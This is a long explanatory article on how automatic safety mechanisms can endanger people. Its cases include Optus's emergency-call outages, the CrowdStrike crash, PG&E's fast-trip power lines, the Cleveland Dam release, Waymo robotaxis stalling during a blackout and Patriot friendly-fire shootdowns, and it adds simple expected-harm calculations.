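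The evidence suggests but does not prove that the timer contributed to the failed calls. The tests show how phones behaved with the 10-second setting, and the comparison with other carriers shows that Optus was different. But the other carriers did not have a locked gateway that day, so nobody knows how many of the 605 attempts would have connected over Optus's network with a longer timer. Optus has since returned the setting to 600 seconds. Surfing Complexity points out that the decision to isolate the firewall was also meant to reduce risk. Both precautions were reasonable given the problem the engineers had in mind, but both seem to have contributed to the failed calls.

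### The Optus outage of 2023

Optus already knew that camping on could fail. On November 8, 2023, a much larger outage cut off phone and internet services for about 10 million people. According to Optus, a surge of routing information exceeded preset safety limits in its routers, the devices that direct traffic through the network. Each router then disconnected itself from the core network to avoid being overwhelmed, much as each Iberian relay protected its own power plant. Together, these disconnections shut down the network.

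Optus first counted 229 failed emergency calls and later corrected the figure to at least 2,697, according to the Parliament of Australia's *The Optus network outage*. ABC's *Telcos to be forced to share real-time outage information after Optus triple-0* (2024) reports that a government review by Richard Bean found Optus's 3G towers had stayed on even though they could no longer carry calls. Phones that detected an Optus tower could therefore stay on it instead of switching to a working network.

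The remedy is "wilting", in which a tower that has lost its connection to the core network stops transmitting, so phones no longer detect it and look for another carrier. Australia strengthened its wilting rules in April 2025, but the changes took effect on November 1, after the September outage. They probably would not have helped much anyway, because they apply only to isolated towers, and the towers in that outage could still carry ordinary calls. Switching those towers off regardless would have pushed emergency calls to other networks, but everyone in the area would have lost ordinary service.

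Faults in fallback arrangements can also stay hidden for years, because most phones never need them. In October 2025, Telstra, Australia's largest carrier, reported that some older Samsung phones might not reach Triple Zero if the Telstra and Optus networks were unavailable and only Vodafone's remained. The Department of Infrastructure's *Supplementary Submission to the Environment and Communications References Committee* (2026) says that software updates could repair some of these phones, but that about 49,000 others could not be repaired this way.

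Australian carriers must stop serving phones that cannot reach the emergency number. When they closed their 3G networks in 2024, they blocked around 276,000 devices. The rule is mostly sound, because a phone that can never call an ambulance may give its owner a false sense of security. It is harder to justify for the 49,000 Samsung phones that failed only in a rare combination of outages. Until their owners replace them, they are without a phone that would nearly always have connected an emergency call. The department says carriers are offering support such as discounted replacements.

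### How many people died in the 2025 outage

Sources link the September 2025 outage to two, three or four deaths. Rue apologised that month for the deaths of four people who could not reach emergency services, according to Al Jazeera's *Singapore telecom apologises over outage linked to deaths in Australia*. Chisholm later told parliament that the failure was linked to three deaths. When Optus published the Schott review in December, *Inquiry into deadly Optus emergency call outage found failures in firewall upgrade* (Manekar and Lahiri, 2025) and Michael West Media's *'Mistakes, gaps' during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* (2025) both reported two. In July 2026, iTnews' *Optus' 13-hour outage in 2025 lands it back in court* still referred to four.

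Some of the disagreement probably arises because no one has much data on both the calls and their consequences. The Department of Infrastructure says privacy rules usually limit it to anonymous data on calls, while state authorities hold the information about what happened to the callers. Even when a death and a failed call are clearly linked, the order of events may be unknown. Six days after the Optus outage, calls to Triple Zero from the phone of another carrier's customer failed because the phone's software was outdated. The department could not establish whether the calls were made before or after the customer died.

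Reports on the most detailed inquiry so far give the figure as two, though Optus commissioned that inquiry. None of these counts shows how many people would have survived if their calls had connected.

Optus initially told the department that the problem might have affected up to 10 calls, and the department learned the real scale only on the following afternoon. The failed calls had never reached the core emergency systems, so Optus had to search for them deeper in the network, which took around 12 hours. Staff then checked on the callers manually. For someone who had called for an ambulance, the failure therefore lasted well after Nokia unlocked the gateway. Optus says it has since cut the search to about 90 minutes and is testing automatic text messages to people whose calls fail.

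ACMA (2026), the Australian communications regulator, has sued Optus over 1,005 alleged breaches of two separate duties, to connect emergency calls and to carry them, so the figure is not a count of failed calls. The court may eventually establish some of the facts.

### How a security update stopped hospital computers

On July 19, 2024, a security program called Falcon disabled hospital computers. Falcon, made by the US company CrowdStrike, watches computers for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where it can observe nearly everything the computer does and is difficult for an intruder to switch off. But unlike an error in an ordinary program, an error in the kernel usually stops the whole computer.

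CrowdStrike regularly sent Falcon small files describing suspicious behaviour to look for. One file that morning caused Falcon to read memory it should not have used, which crashed Windows. When the computer restarted, Falcon often loaded the same file and crashed it again. Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Many belonged to hospitals, airlines, banks and emergency call centres.

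Hospitals lost access to patient records and appointment systems, and some postponed non-urgent operations. Staff could fall back on paper, but they would then lack patients' earlier test results and automatic warnings about drug interactions. The harm to patients is difficult to measure for the same reason as in the Optus case. A hospital can count postponed operations, but it may never find out which patients became sicker because a result arrived late.

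As with AT&T, withdrawing the error was much quicker than recovering from it. AT&T's phones had all reconnected at once and overwhelmed the network. CrowdStrike replaced its file after about 80 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet downloaded it, but a computer that kept crashing could not reliably stay on long enough to receive the replacement. Technicians had to start many machines, including those in hospitals, in a restricted mode and delete the file one computer at a time.

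### Why many copies of one defence can fail together

A hospital with many computers can normally tolerate the loss of a few. This protection depends on the computers failing separately. Suppose that each of n computers stops on a given day with probability p, independently of the others, and that a faulty update stops all of them with probability q. The probability that every computer stops is

q + (1 − q)·pⁿ.

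Suppose each computer has a 1 in 100 chance of stopping on a given day because of its own fault, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that an update stops them all. Two computers will then both stop on about 2 days in 10,000, with half of this risk coming from separate faults and half from the update. With five computers, the chance that separate faults stop all of them is 1 in 10 billion, but the total risk is still about 1 in 10,000. Adding more computers with the same software does not reduce it below that. The update is a common-cause failure, like a single wrong signal that makes two sensors give false readings.

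Optus's routers had the same weakness in 2023, since many of them had similar safety limits and responded to the same surge. At AT&T, one automated response covered every customer in the country. The 2025 Optus outage fits the pattern less well, because Nokia locked one gateway and the rest of the country was unaffected. The shared weakness was in the fallback, where the same network timer applied to every emergency call and many phones ran similar software.

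Using different defences in different places would limit the damage. A hospital could run one security product on half its computers and a competitor's on the other half. If each product had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disastrous update on a given day, and the two companies' errors were independent, the chance of losing every computer would fall to 1 in 100 million. The chance of losing at least half would roughly double, to 2 in 10,000. The hospital would also have to pay for two products and train its staff to use both. This may be worthwhile for a large hospital, since half the computers can keep urgent care running. A small clinic might reasonably prefer one product and good paper records.

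Security can also be a reason to update every computer at once, because when criminals begin to use a new method of attack, each computer without the update remains exposed. Staged release, in which a company updates a small group first and watches for problems, is slower. AT&T's new component was meant to expand capacity, and Nokia's firewall upgrade was planned weeks in advance, so neither company had a comparable reason to hurry. In a later notice on outages, the FCC recommended practices for preparing and testing network changes, and noted that all of them had existed for almost a decade or longer.

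## When does an automatic "safe state" endanger people?

Shutting off a power line keeps it from starting a wildfire, but endangers anyone on that line who needs an electric oxygen machine to breathe. Whether a safe state is safe therefore depends on who needs protecting. California offers a well-measured example, because its largest utilities set many of their lines to trip faster than usual, and the regulator has made one utility count the people who lose power.

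### California's fast-trip power lines

Relays on local power lines normally wait a moment before they trip, so that a fuse nearer the fault can clear it and keep the outage small. In that moment, a branch on the line can drop sparks onto dry grass. Fast-trip settings make the relay more sensitive and shorten its delay. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Protective Equipment and Device Settings (PEDS)*, devices with these settings cut the power within a tenth of a second. San Diego's utility has used them since about 2010 and turns them on remotely when forecasters expect extreme fire weather. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which serves much of northern and central California, tried them on 11,500 miles of line in 2021 and extended them to every circuit in its high fire-threat districts the next year.

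The utilities also switch lines off before dangerous weather. They can announce those shutoffs, so a person with a ventilator has time to charge a battery or leave. They can't warn people about a fast trip, because they can't predict when a branch will fall on a line.

PG&E recorded 57 reportable ignitions in its high-threat districts in 2025, the fewest since its records began in 2015, according to PG&E's *Annual Implementation Report for 2025 Wildfire Mitigation Plan* (2026). The total was about 58% below the average for 2019 to 2021. Only one of the fires burned ten acres or more, compared with 11 in 2024. PG&E attributes the decline mainly to fast trips and planned shutoffs together, and in 2025 it also buried more than 330 miles of line and worked on 1.3 million trees, so fast trips alone cannot explain the whole decline.

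By a narrower measure, which covers only lines with the settings on days of elevated fire risk, PG&E puts the ignition rate 69% below its level before the program. That figure includes the effect of a newer detector for faults that draw too little current to trip an ordinary relay, such as a broken wire lying on dry ground. PG&E thinks this detector prevented 45 ignitions in 2025.

PG&E's figures for 2024 vary with the method of counting. *EPSS fact sheet 2025* (2025) gives a 65% reduction under elevated-risk conditions, while an announcement carried by Crossings TV gives more than 72% for reportable ignitions on primary distribution lines. Both use 2018 to 2020 as the baseline. All of these figures are the company's own before-and-after comparisons, which changes in weather from year to year could also affect. A comparison with similar lines that lack the settings would be better, but PG&E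 has few left in its high-threat districts. Even so, a reduction of well over half is large enough that the settings probably prevent many fires.

### Who loses power

In 2021, PG&E's customers had roughly 600 fast-trip outages. According to RCRC, an association of rural California counties, some of the early ones followed light rain or contact with wildlife, and a few small communities had more than a dozen each. A squirrel on a line causes a real electrical fault, so a relay that trips has operated correctly by NERC's definition. But with respect to wildfire, the trip is false if the ground is too wet to burn.

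In a letter quoted by Lookout Santa Cruz, county supervisor Bruce McPherson told the regulator that the outages were "a life safety and health issue". He wrote that residents with wells could not pump water and that older people depended on power for medical equipment. On October 25, 2021, the regulator's president ordered PG&E to report every month on who lost power.

PG&E counted 1,413 fast-trip outages in the first eight months of 2022, RCRC reported. They affected more than 1.27 million customers, including 27,625 on medical baseline (a discount program for people with medical needs for electricity) and 19,166 on life support. These figures presumably count a household once for each outage it had. The outages also reached 47 hospitals and 948 schools. The average outage cut off about 900 customers, around 20 of them on medical baseline.

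The program has changed since then. It covered 1.8 million customers in 2024, and more than half of them had no outage while the settings were on, according to the announcement on Crossings TV. Up to about 900,000 customers therefore had at least one. In 2025, the average interruption lasted 137 minutes, against a target of 165. Many backup batteries for medical equipment would last that long, but the average doesn't show how long the longest outages lasted.

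The counts also have gaps. For each outage, PG&E must report the customers who rely on well water, but it generally does not know who they are, according to its *EPSS Monthly Outages Report* (2026). It counts only those who documented a well when they applied for a generator rebate. The required data cover people at risk but not injuries or deaths, so they cannot show how much harm the outages cause.

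The regulator, CPUC, was slow to set rules for fast-trip settings. In July 2022, RCRC and several community power suppliers asked for rules, but the three largest utilities opposed the request. Four years later, the CPUC staff's *SED Monthly Performance Report* (2026) still described formal guidance as limited, and only PG&E had to report fast-trip outages separately.

That will change in 2027 under CPUC's *Decision Adopting Unified Investor-Owned Utility Customer Reliability Report* (2026). All three utilities will have to mark each outage on a circuit where fast-trip settings were on, and state how many medical baseline customers it affected. They must also explain whether changes to the settings contributed to repeated outages. The count will still include some outages that would have happened anyway, such as when a tree brought the line down. According to RCRC's *CPUC Adopts New Reliability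 Reporting Requirements for Large Investor-Owned Utilities* (2026), the regulator declined to make utilities identify remedies for circuits with chronic outages.

Energy Safety (2024), the state office that oversees utilities' wildfire work, addressed harm more directly. When it approved PG&E's 2025 plan, it told the company to improve its evaluation of how the settings affect safety. PG&E's *2026-2028 Wildfire Mitigation Plan* includes one risk model for ignitions and another for fast-trip outages.

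### When is acting better than waiting?

Suppose a relay detects a possible fault, and p is the chance that the danger is real. If the relay trips when there is no danger, it causes harm H_false. If it stays closed when the danger is real, the result is harm H_miss. The expected harm is (1 − p)·H_false from tripping and p·H_miss from waiting. Tripping is better when

p·H_miss > (1 − p)·H_false,

which rearranges to

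p > H_false / (H_false + H_miss).

If a false trip and a missed danger are equally harmful, the relay should trip only when danger is more likely than not. If a missed danger is 99 times as harmful, a 1% chance of danger is enough to justify tripping.

The value of p is often lower than a detector's accuracy suggests. As an illustration, suppose the danger is real in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and the detector catches 99% of real dangers but also gives a false alarm in 1% of harmless checks. In 100,000 checks there are 100 real dangers, of which it catches 99. It also raises 999 false alarms among the 99,900 harmless checks. When it raises an alarm, the chance that the danger is real is therefore

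p = 99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 9%.

Acting on every alarm is right only if a missed danger is at least about ten times as harmful as a false trip. If danger is present in only 1 of 10,000 checks, the probability p that an alarm from the same detector is real falls to about 1%, and a missed danger must be about 100 times as harmful. This is a good reason to turn fast-trip settings on in dry weather and off when the ground is wet, since a fault is more likely to start a fire on a dry day, even though the relay is no more accurate.

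By PG&E's figures, the 57 ignitions in 2025 were 58% below the earlier average, so that average was about 136 a year and 2025 had about 79 fewer. If fast trips prevented all 79, and 2025 had as many outages as the first eight months of 2022, about one outage in 18 prevented an ignition. The program would then be worthwhile if an ignition is at least 17 times as harmful as an unnecessary outage. This estimate is rough, and the true share could be quite different, because the outage count comes from 2022 and fast trips may not account for the whole decline.

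An ignition may well be that harmful on average, but the average is hard to estimate because most ignitions stay small and a few become enormous fires. The Dixie Fire of 2021, which began when a tree fell onto one of PG&E's distribution lines, burned nearly a million acres. A single fire that size could do more harm than thousands of short outages, but a utility could go several years without one and conclude that its settings were too cautious.

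The rule also treats a correct trip as harmless. In reality, a ventilator loses its supply whether or not there is a branch on the line. If every trip causes harm C, and a real danger left alone causes harm M, tripping is better when

p > C / M.

This is the same rule with H_false = C and H_miss = M − C, so H_miss should include only the extra harm from failing to act. If C is larger than M, the system should not act even when the danger is certain (p = 1).

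Adding up harm in this way can favour a trip that benefits a town but kills one resident. The relay cannot treat that resident differently, because it makes one decision for everybody on the line. The utility can reduce C without changing the relay. In 2025, PG&E supplied more than 2,100 portable batteries and 1,600 permanent ones to customers at risk from fast trips or planned shutoffs. It also divided lines into smaller sections so that each trip affects fewer people. The batteries seem few compared with the 27,625 medical baseline customers counted in eight months of 2022, but that count probably includes some customers more than once, and PG&E had supplied other batteries in earlier years.

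### Cleveland Dam

The spillway gate's controls at Cleveland Dam took no account of people in the river. On October 1, 2020, after the programming error described earlier, the flow rose from 50 to 325 cubic metres a second, an increase that would fill an Olympic swimming pool about every nine seconds.

The gate is a hollow steel drum, 21 metres wide and 7 metres tall, that floats in a chamber of water. Letting water out of the chamber lowers the drum and opens the spillway. According to *Cleveland Dam (British Columbia, 2020)*, drum gates have a well-known history of lowering unexpectedly because of equipment failures or human error. Below this gate, part of the river runs through a granite canyon with nearly vertical walls, more than 40 metres high in places. When the water rose, two men escaped by using trees to pull themselves up a cliff. There was no public alarm to warn the father and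 son who died.

The dam's owner had known about the danger for almost two decades. In response to the 2001 release, it had installed the gate's electronic control system on consultants' advice. The second unexpected release, in June 2002, happened while staff were bringing that system into service, according to Metro Vancouver.

Most of the precautions that followed protected the dam's staff or helped them monitor it. Metro Vancouver added internal alarms, cameras and a river gauge, and wrote lockout procedures for employees working in the channel below the dam. It put up more warning signs for anglers, who stood in the same channel. It considered a public warning system but decided against it because of technical difficulties. According to Metro Vancouver, a formal public safety assessment earlier in 2020 found the dam consistent with industry best practice.

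The owner may still have considered a false opening dangerous, as it had assessed the risks to workers and the public after the 2002 release. But a long period without an accident can make H_false look smaller than it is. No similar release occurred for 18 years, while fishermen, kayakers and hikers continued to use the river. The regional park along its upper section had almost a million visitors in 2022.

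A week after the deaths, Metro Vancouver announced that it would lower the gate, which opens it, and leave it down all winter, with water flowing steadily over the spillway. An open gate is much less dangerous when it does not move, because people can see that the river is high and stay out. On October 1, the water rose around people who had entered the river when it was low. For them, a safe state would have been a limit on how quickly the flow could change, rather than a particular gate position.

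### Robotaxis in a power cut

A driverless car that is unsure what to do often stops and asks a remote worker for help. This is usually sensible, since one stopped car delays a few people and a wrong move could kill someone. On December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation in San Francisco cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo robotaxis then stopped in the road, some in the middle of intersections (Fortune, 2025).

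Waymo said that its cars treat each dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but that the scale of the San Francisco power outage had created unusual conditions (Friedman, 2025, *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage*). Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, thought that requests for help had overwhelmed Waymo's ability to respond, and called this an "operational management failure" (quoted in Mexico Business News, *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*).

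Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 remote workers spend three minutes on each car, so they can help 400 cars an hour. If 40 cars an hour need help, almost none has to wait, but if 800 need it at once, the last will wait about two hours. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that mobile networks also failed during the real outage. So the same power cut could both make a car need help and prevent it from reaching anyone.

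The exact number of stranded cars is unclear. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, says that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. "Stoppages" is probably the more accurate term, because Fortune put the city fleet at hundreds of cars, and one car can stop several times. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand.

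At a hearing in March 2026, city supervisor Bilal Mahmood showed video of fire trucks and buses stuck behind the cars. Stopping had protected the cars' passengers and people nearby from a wrong move, but it delayed help for anyone waiting for one of those fire trucks. A stop also does more harm when more cars have already stopped, because drivers can go around one car but may be unable to get past several. A stopping rule that is right for one car can therefore be wrong for a fleet. Waymo suspended its service that Saturday and resumed it the following afternoon, but in an earthquake or a large fire, a city might need the streets clear within minutes.

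### Carbon dioxide fire suppression

Some fire suppression systems fill a closed space, such as a ship's engine room, with carbon dioxide. The gas displaces the oxygen the fire needs and leaves no water on electrical equipment. To put out a typical fire, the gas has to make up about a third of the air. At that concentration, a person can lose consciousness within a minute and die soon afterwards. Accidental releases between 1940 and 1975 alone killed dozens of people.

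Here C can exceed M. If the room is empty, a release harms nobody, and even a small chance of fire may justify it. If somebody is inside and could walk away from a small fire, releasing the gas immediately may be worse than letting the fire burn, even if the fire is certain. A more accurate smoke detector would not help, because it would not show whether the room is occupied. An alarm and a delay before the release can give people time to leave, but also give the fire time to grow.

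The danger also depends on which gas the system releases. Carbon dioxide has replaced halon in some systems because halon damages the ozone layer. People can survive brief exposure to halon at the concentrations that normally extinguish a fire. *Carbon Dioxide as a Fire Suppressant* (2000), a review by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), covers deaths and injuries from carbon dioxide systems. The EPA was concerned that staff who were used to halon might not recognise the special hazards of carbon dioxide. A worker who had learned that a halon discharge was survivable could respond too slowly to the same alarm in a carbon dioxide system.

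These systems can also kill when there is no fire and no detector has raised an alarm. The US Coast Guard has warned that accidental releases and leaks have killed crew members, technicians and inspectors, according to WorkBoat, a trade magazine. Maintenance is dangerous because people work close to the equipment while testing or changing it. The Coast Guard cited two recent releases that put both the crew and its own inspectors at risk.

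## What happens when air defence fires over the people it protects?

Air-defence batteries protect cities and bases by shooting down approaching aircraft, missiles and drones. A missile strike cannot be reversed the way a utility can switch a tripped power line back on. A mistaken shot can kill the crew of a friendly aircraft, and even a correct one sends explosives and metal over the people below. The Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence system, has a record of both problems.

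### How a battery decides to fire

A battery's radar detects an object and follows it. A computer uses the successive readings to build a track, which records the object's position and movement. Software then classifies the track, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile, by comparing it with stored criteria. The battery can also use identification friend or foe (IFF), which sends a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. An aircraft that doesn't reply may still be friendly, because its equipment may have failed. The crew add information from outside the system and apply their rules of engagement, the orders that specify when they may fire.

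An air-defence system has to infer what an object is from incomplete evidence, whereas a grid relay only compares a voltage with a limit.

A Patriot crew's part in the final decision to fire depends on the system's mode. *Patriot Wars* describes two modes, and is by Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory whose work on the Patriot goes back more than 35 years. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it (human in the loop). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (human on the loop). In both modes, the crew can still abort a missile in flight.

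Hawley's main criticism is that the automatic mode gives crews few points at which they can influence what the system does. A contractor's engineer told him that the mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works much lower, where air traffic is denser and harder to tell apart. When the Army introduced the Patriot in the 1980s, it therefore advised crews not to use the automatic mode.

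In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode because Iraqi ballistic missiles left too little time for a person to take part in each step of an engagement. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no crew shot one down, and the Army ended the war confident in the system. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about the risks of relying on automation in air defence, but he says it had no effect.

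### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Early on March 23, 2003, local time, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission in the Iraq war, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* reports that the battery fired because it mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar transmitters.

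Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told parliament that the Patriot battery had been following its self-defence rules of engagement. The official inquiry blamed several factors, including a failure of the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system. According to FlightGlobal (2004), investigators suspected a power failure that the crew could not see because the equipment appeared to be working normally. They also named the Patriot's classification criteria, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training as key factors. FlightGlobal says the battery was in "autonomous mode" for a reason connected with its communications equipment. This probably means that it was working apart from the wider network, and does not show that the launch was automatic.

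After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. They kept batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. The precaution contributed to the next shootdown. Electromagnetic interference created a false track, which the system classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only meant to prepare. He either did not know or did not remember that his batteries were in automatic mode, in which the first available launcher would fire.

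There was no ballistic missile, but a US Navy F-18 was nearby. The interceptor carried its own seeker for the last part of the flight, and the seeker found the aircraft. The pilot died, according to New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026).

An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight bias. He doubts that the crew ever knew for certain that they had hit an F-18, since they believed they were shooting at a missile. The ability to abort helps only if the crew learns in time that the target is wrong.

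### Why the crews trusted the system

Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements in the 2003 campaign, two of them against friendly aircraft. That error rate seems too high to trust, but a crew could not easily have noticed the problem beforehand. Suppose the system classifies 9,999 of every 10,000 friendly flights correctly, so that over 20,000 flights it mistakes two for missiles. If nine real missiles arrive in the same period and the crews accept every classification, two of their 11 engagements are mistakes. The number of flights and the accuracy are invented, but the example shows how a system can be right almost all the time and still be wrong in a large share of the cases where it recommends firing.

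After 1991 the Army gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people, which made them less likely to question the system. Hawley says the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do, in a command climate of excessive confidence in the system's reliability. In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Even an experienced operator would struggle to work out what was in the surrounding airspace and challenge the computer within that minute. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against other evidence, also suggest that operators would find it hard to challenge the computer.

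Hawley had predicted the problem 11 years earlier, and so has a stake in this explanation. But the British inquiry, which had no such stake, also named training and classification among the main factors.

The Army has since added more oversight to engagement decisions, and it teaches trainees to question the system's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that training times had not grown much and were still too short for such a complex job. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever its official mode.

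### The blast in Bahrain

Early on March 9, 2026, ten days into the US war with Iran, an explosion over the Mahazza neighbourhood on Bahrain's Sitra island injured 32 people, including children, and damaged about 60 homes. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, said that day that an Iranian drone had struck a residential neighbourhood. Bahrain also blamed a drone.

Lewis, Duitsman and Lair (2026), researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, reached a different conclusion in *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*. They studied a video filmed near a Patriot battery about seven kilometres from the damaged houses. In the video, smoke from an earlier interceptor climbs steeply, but a second interceptor flies low towards the horizon and starts to descend. It disappears behind a building, and 1.3 seconds later there is a flash. The researchers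 used the viewing angle and distance to calculate that the interceptor was about 240 metres above sea level when it disappeared. At its estimated speed, it would have been over the neighbourhood when the flash occurred.

The damage fits an explosion in the air. It was spread along four streets and there was no crater, whereas the type of Iranian drone the researchers considered usually explodes on impact and leaves one badly damaged spot. Fragments had also pierced the wall of a house about 120 metres further along the interceptor's path. The researchers found no drone debris in the published images.

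They have "moderate-to-high confidence" that an American-operated Patriot interceptor passed over the neighbourhood at the time of the explosion, and they believe it caused most of the damage. The battery's site had been in use since at least 2009, and Bahrain had no Patriots of its own before 2024. They are less sure why the interceptor exploded there. They think the battery most likely fired two interceptors at one target and the second malfunctioned. The interceptor may instead have hit a low-flying drone, or the battery may have fired at a false radar return, as in the F-18 case. The interceptor may also have missed and a drone exploded by itself, but this would require several coincidences.

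A Reuters investigation carried by Military Times tested parts of this analysis. Reuters confirmed where the video was filmed and where the damage occurred, and a digital forensics specialist found no obvious sign that the video was faked. Two targeting experts and a Patriot expert saw no reason to dispute the conclusion. In response to questions from Reuters, Bahrain's government acknowledged for the first time that a Patriot had been involved. A spokesperson said the missile had intercepted an Iranian drone in mid-air and saved lives, and that neither the missile nor the drone had hit the ground directly. The government would not say whose battery had fired. Neither Bahrain nor the United States has published evidence that a drone was there, and Reuters could not establish whether one was.

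The public evidence does not show whether the battery was in automatic or semi-automatic mode, and a launch looks the same on video in either mode. If the interceptor malfunctioned, the mode may have made little difference to the people below, since a crew that approved a justified launch could not have foreseen where the missile would go. The researchers estimate that the flash came less than 12 seconds after launch. To abort the missile in that time, somebody would have had to notice the wrong path almost immediately, and debris would still have fallen.

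### How a successful interception can hurt people below

The problem would remain even if Bahrain's account were correct, because intercepting a drone does not make its explosives disappear, and the interceptor adds explosives and unburnt fuel of its own. Whatever does not burn up falls, along with fragments that keep much of the interceptor's speed. A fragment's kinetic energy is ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. At 1.2 kilometres a second, roughly the researchers' estimate for this interceptor, each kilogram carries 720 kilojoules, about as much as a small car at 125 kilometres an hour. Height offers some protection, because air slows small fragments quickly and the blast weakens before it reaches the ground. The pattern of damage in Mahazza suggests that the explosion was at 100 metres or less, too low for either effect to help much.

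Whether such a shot is worth taking depends on where the drone would otherwise have hit. In terms of the earlier rule for fire suppression, C is the harm from the interception and M is the harm from letting the drone continue. M could easily exceed C if the drone was heading for a crowded building, but firing over houses would be indefensible if it was heading for open water, even with perfect identification. Lewis and colleagues argue that attempting a low interception over a residential area is irresponsible because it puts civilians in as much danger as the drone does. That judgement is hard to confirm without knowing the drone's target, if there was a drone. Iran struck the oil refinery on the same island that night despite the defences, so one plausible target was close by.

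An interception can also move the danger from one group of people to another. A refinery's workers may be safer because a missile exploded over somebody else's street. Classifying the missile as hostile does not settle whether to shift the danger in this way, and a system that assesses only the incoming object will not factor in the people below.

### Who shot down three American jets over Kuwait?

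On March 2, 2026, a week before the Bahrain blast, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot the jets down by mistake during Iranian attacks. That phrase could refer to a ground-based missile battery or a fighter aircraft.

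Many people assumed an air defence battery was responsible. On March 5 New Lines Magazine wrote that the general consensus pointed to a Kuwaiti Patriot. It presented the incident as a warning about AI in weapons, but acknowledged a report that blamed a fighter jet. In *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense*, Laird treated the cause as settled and described Kuwaiti operators misreading a cluttered radar picture.

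By March 3, ground fire was no longer the leading theory for the loss of the three US F-15s, according to people familiar with the episode cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. A former fighter pilot told the magazine that the survival of all six crew members suggested small heat-seeking missiles fired from behind. ThePrint's *Not Patriot air defence system but Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down 3 American* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on at least three US official sources, that a Kuwaiti pilot had fired by accident. These accounts may share the same few sources, and Janes describes the claim that one jet shot down all three as uncorroborated.

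The US military does not appear to have published the result of its investigation. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on October 5, still lists the three aircraft only as losses to friendly fire. If a pilot did fire, the case is poor evidence against automated batteries. It would show that a person who controls the weapon directly can make the same mistake, though what the pilot's instruments showed is also unknown.

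### Is human control of air defence only nominal?

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Bode and Watts argue that automation has already made human control of air defence meaningless in some situations. They catalogued 28 air-defence systems and examined failures in detail, including the Patriot shootdowns and the destruction of three airliners between 1988 and 2020. In their view, operators often cannot deliberate because the systems are fast and the tasks complex. They add that as designers have automated more tasks, the operator's job has shrunk from active control to passive supervision, a role they call "minimal but impossibly complex".

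They also think this practice has quietly set a standard. At least 89 militaries use air-defence systems, and governments usually treat these as unproblematic because a person is present. If that counts as adequate control, future weapons won't have to provide any more than that. Hawley, who comes from the US Army, supports part of this argument. He writes that the official requirement for "positive human control" has never been clearly defined and can amount to little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

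Bode and Watts propose three conditions for real control, which they want international law to include. Operators must understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to go wrong, know enough about the situation around them, and be able to scrutinise the system's decisions instead of over-trusting them. People should also be able to abort an attack.

Their case studies are all failures, so they show how control can break down but not how often. A more serious difficulty is that scrutiny takes time, which may let attacks through. In an invented example, 20 missiles approach, and automatic engagement stops 18 of them, while requiring human approval for each shot stops only 14. Approval therefore lets four more missiles through, but it also reduces friendly aircraft shot down from two to one. It is worthwhile only if losing that aircraft would be worse than four more missiles reaching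 their targets. With real figures, approval might or might not be worthwhile.

In 2003, after the F-18 shootdown, the US Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get such permission, so the order in effect took the Patriot out of the war. No more ballistic missiles came, so the order was never tested against one.

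On March 1, 2026, the day before the F-15Es went down, a single Iranian drone got past air defences, hit an American command post at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six soldiers. The Army's report says that defences intercepted most of the Iranian strikes in the war's opening hours, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. Radar never detected the drone, The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) reports, so slow approval did not cause these deaths. Loudspeakers had announced an "all clear" about 20 minutes before the strike.

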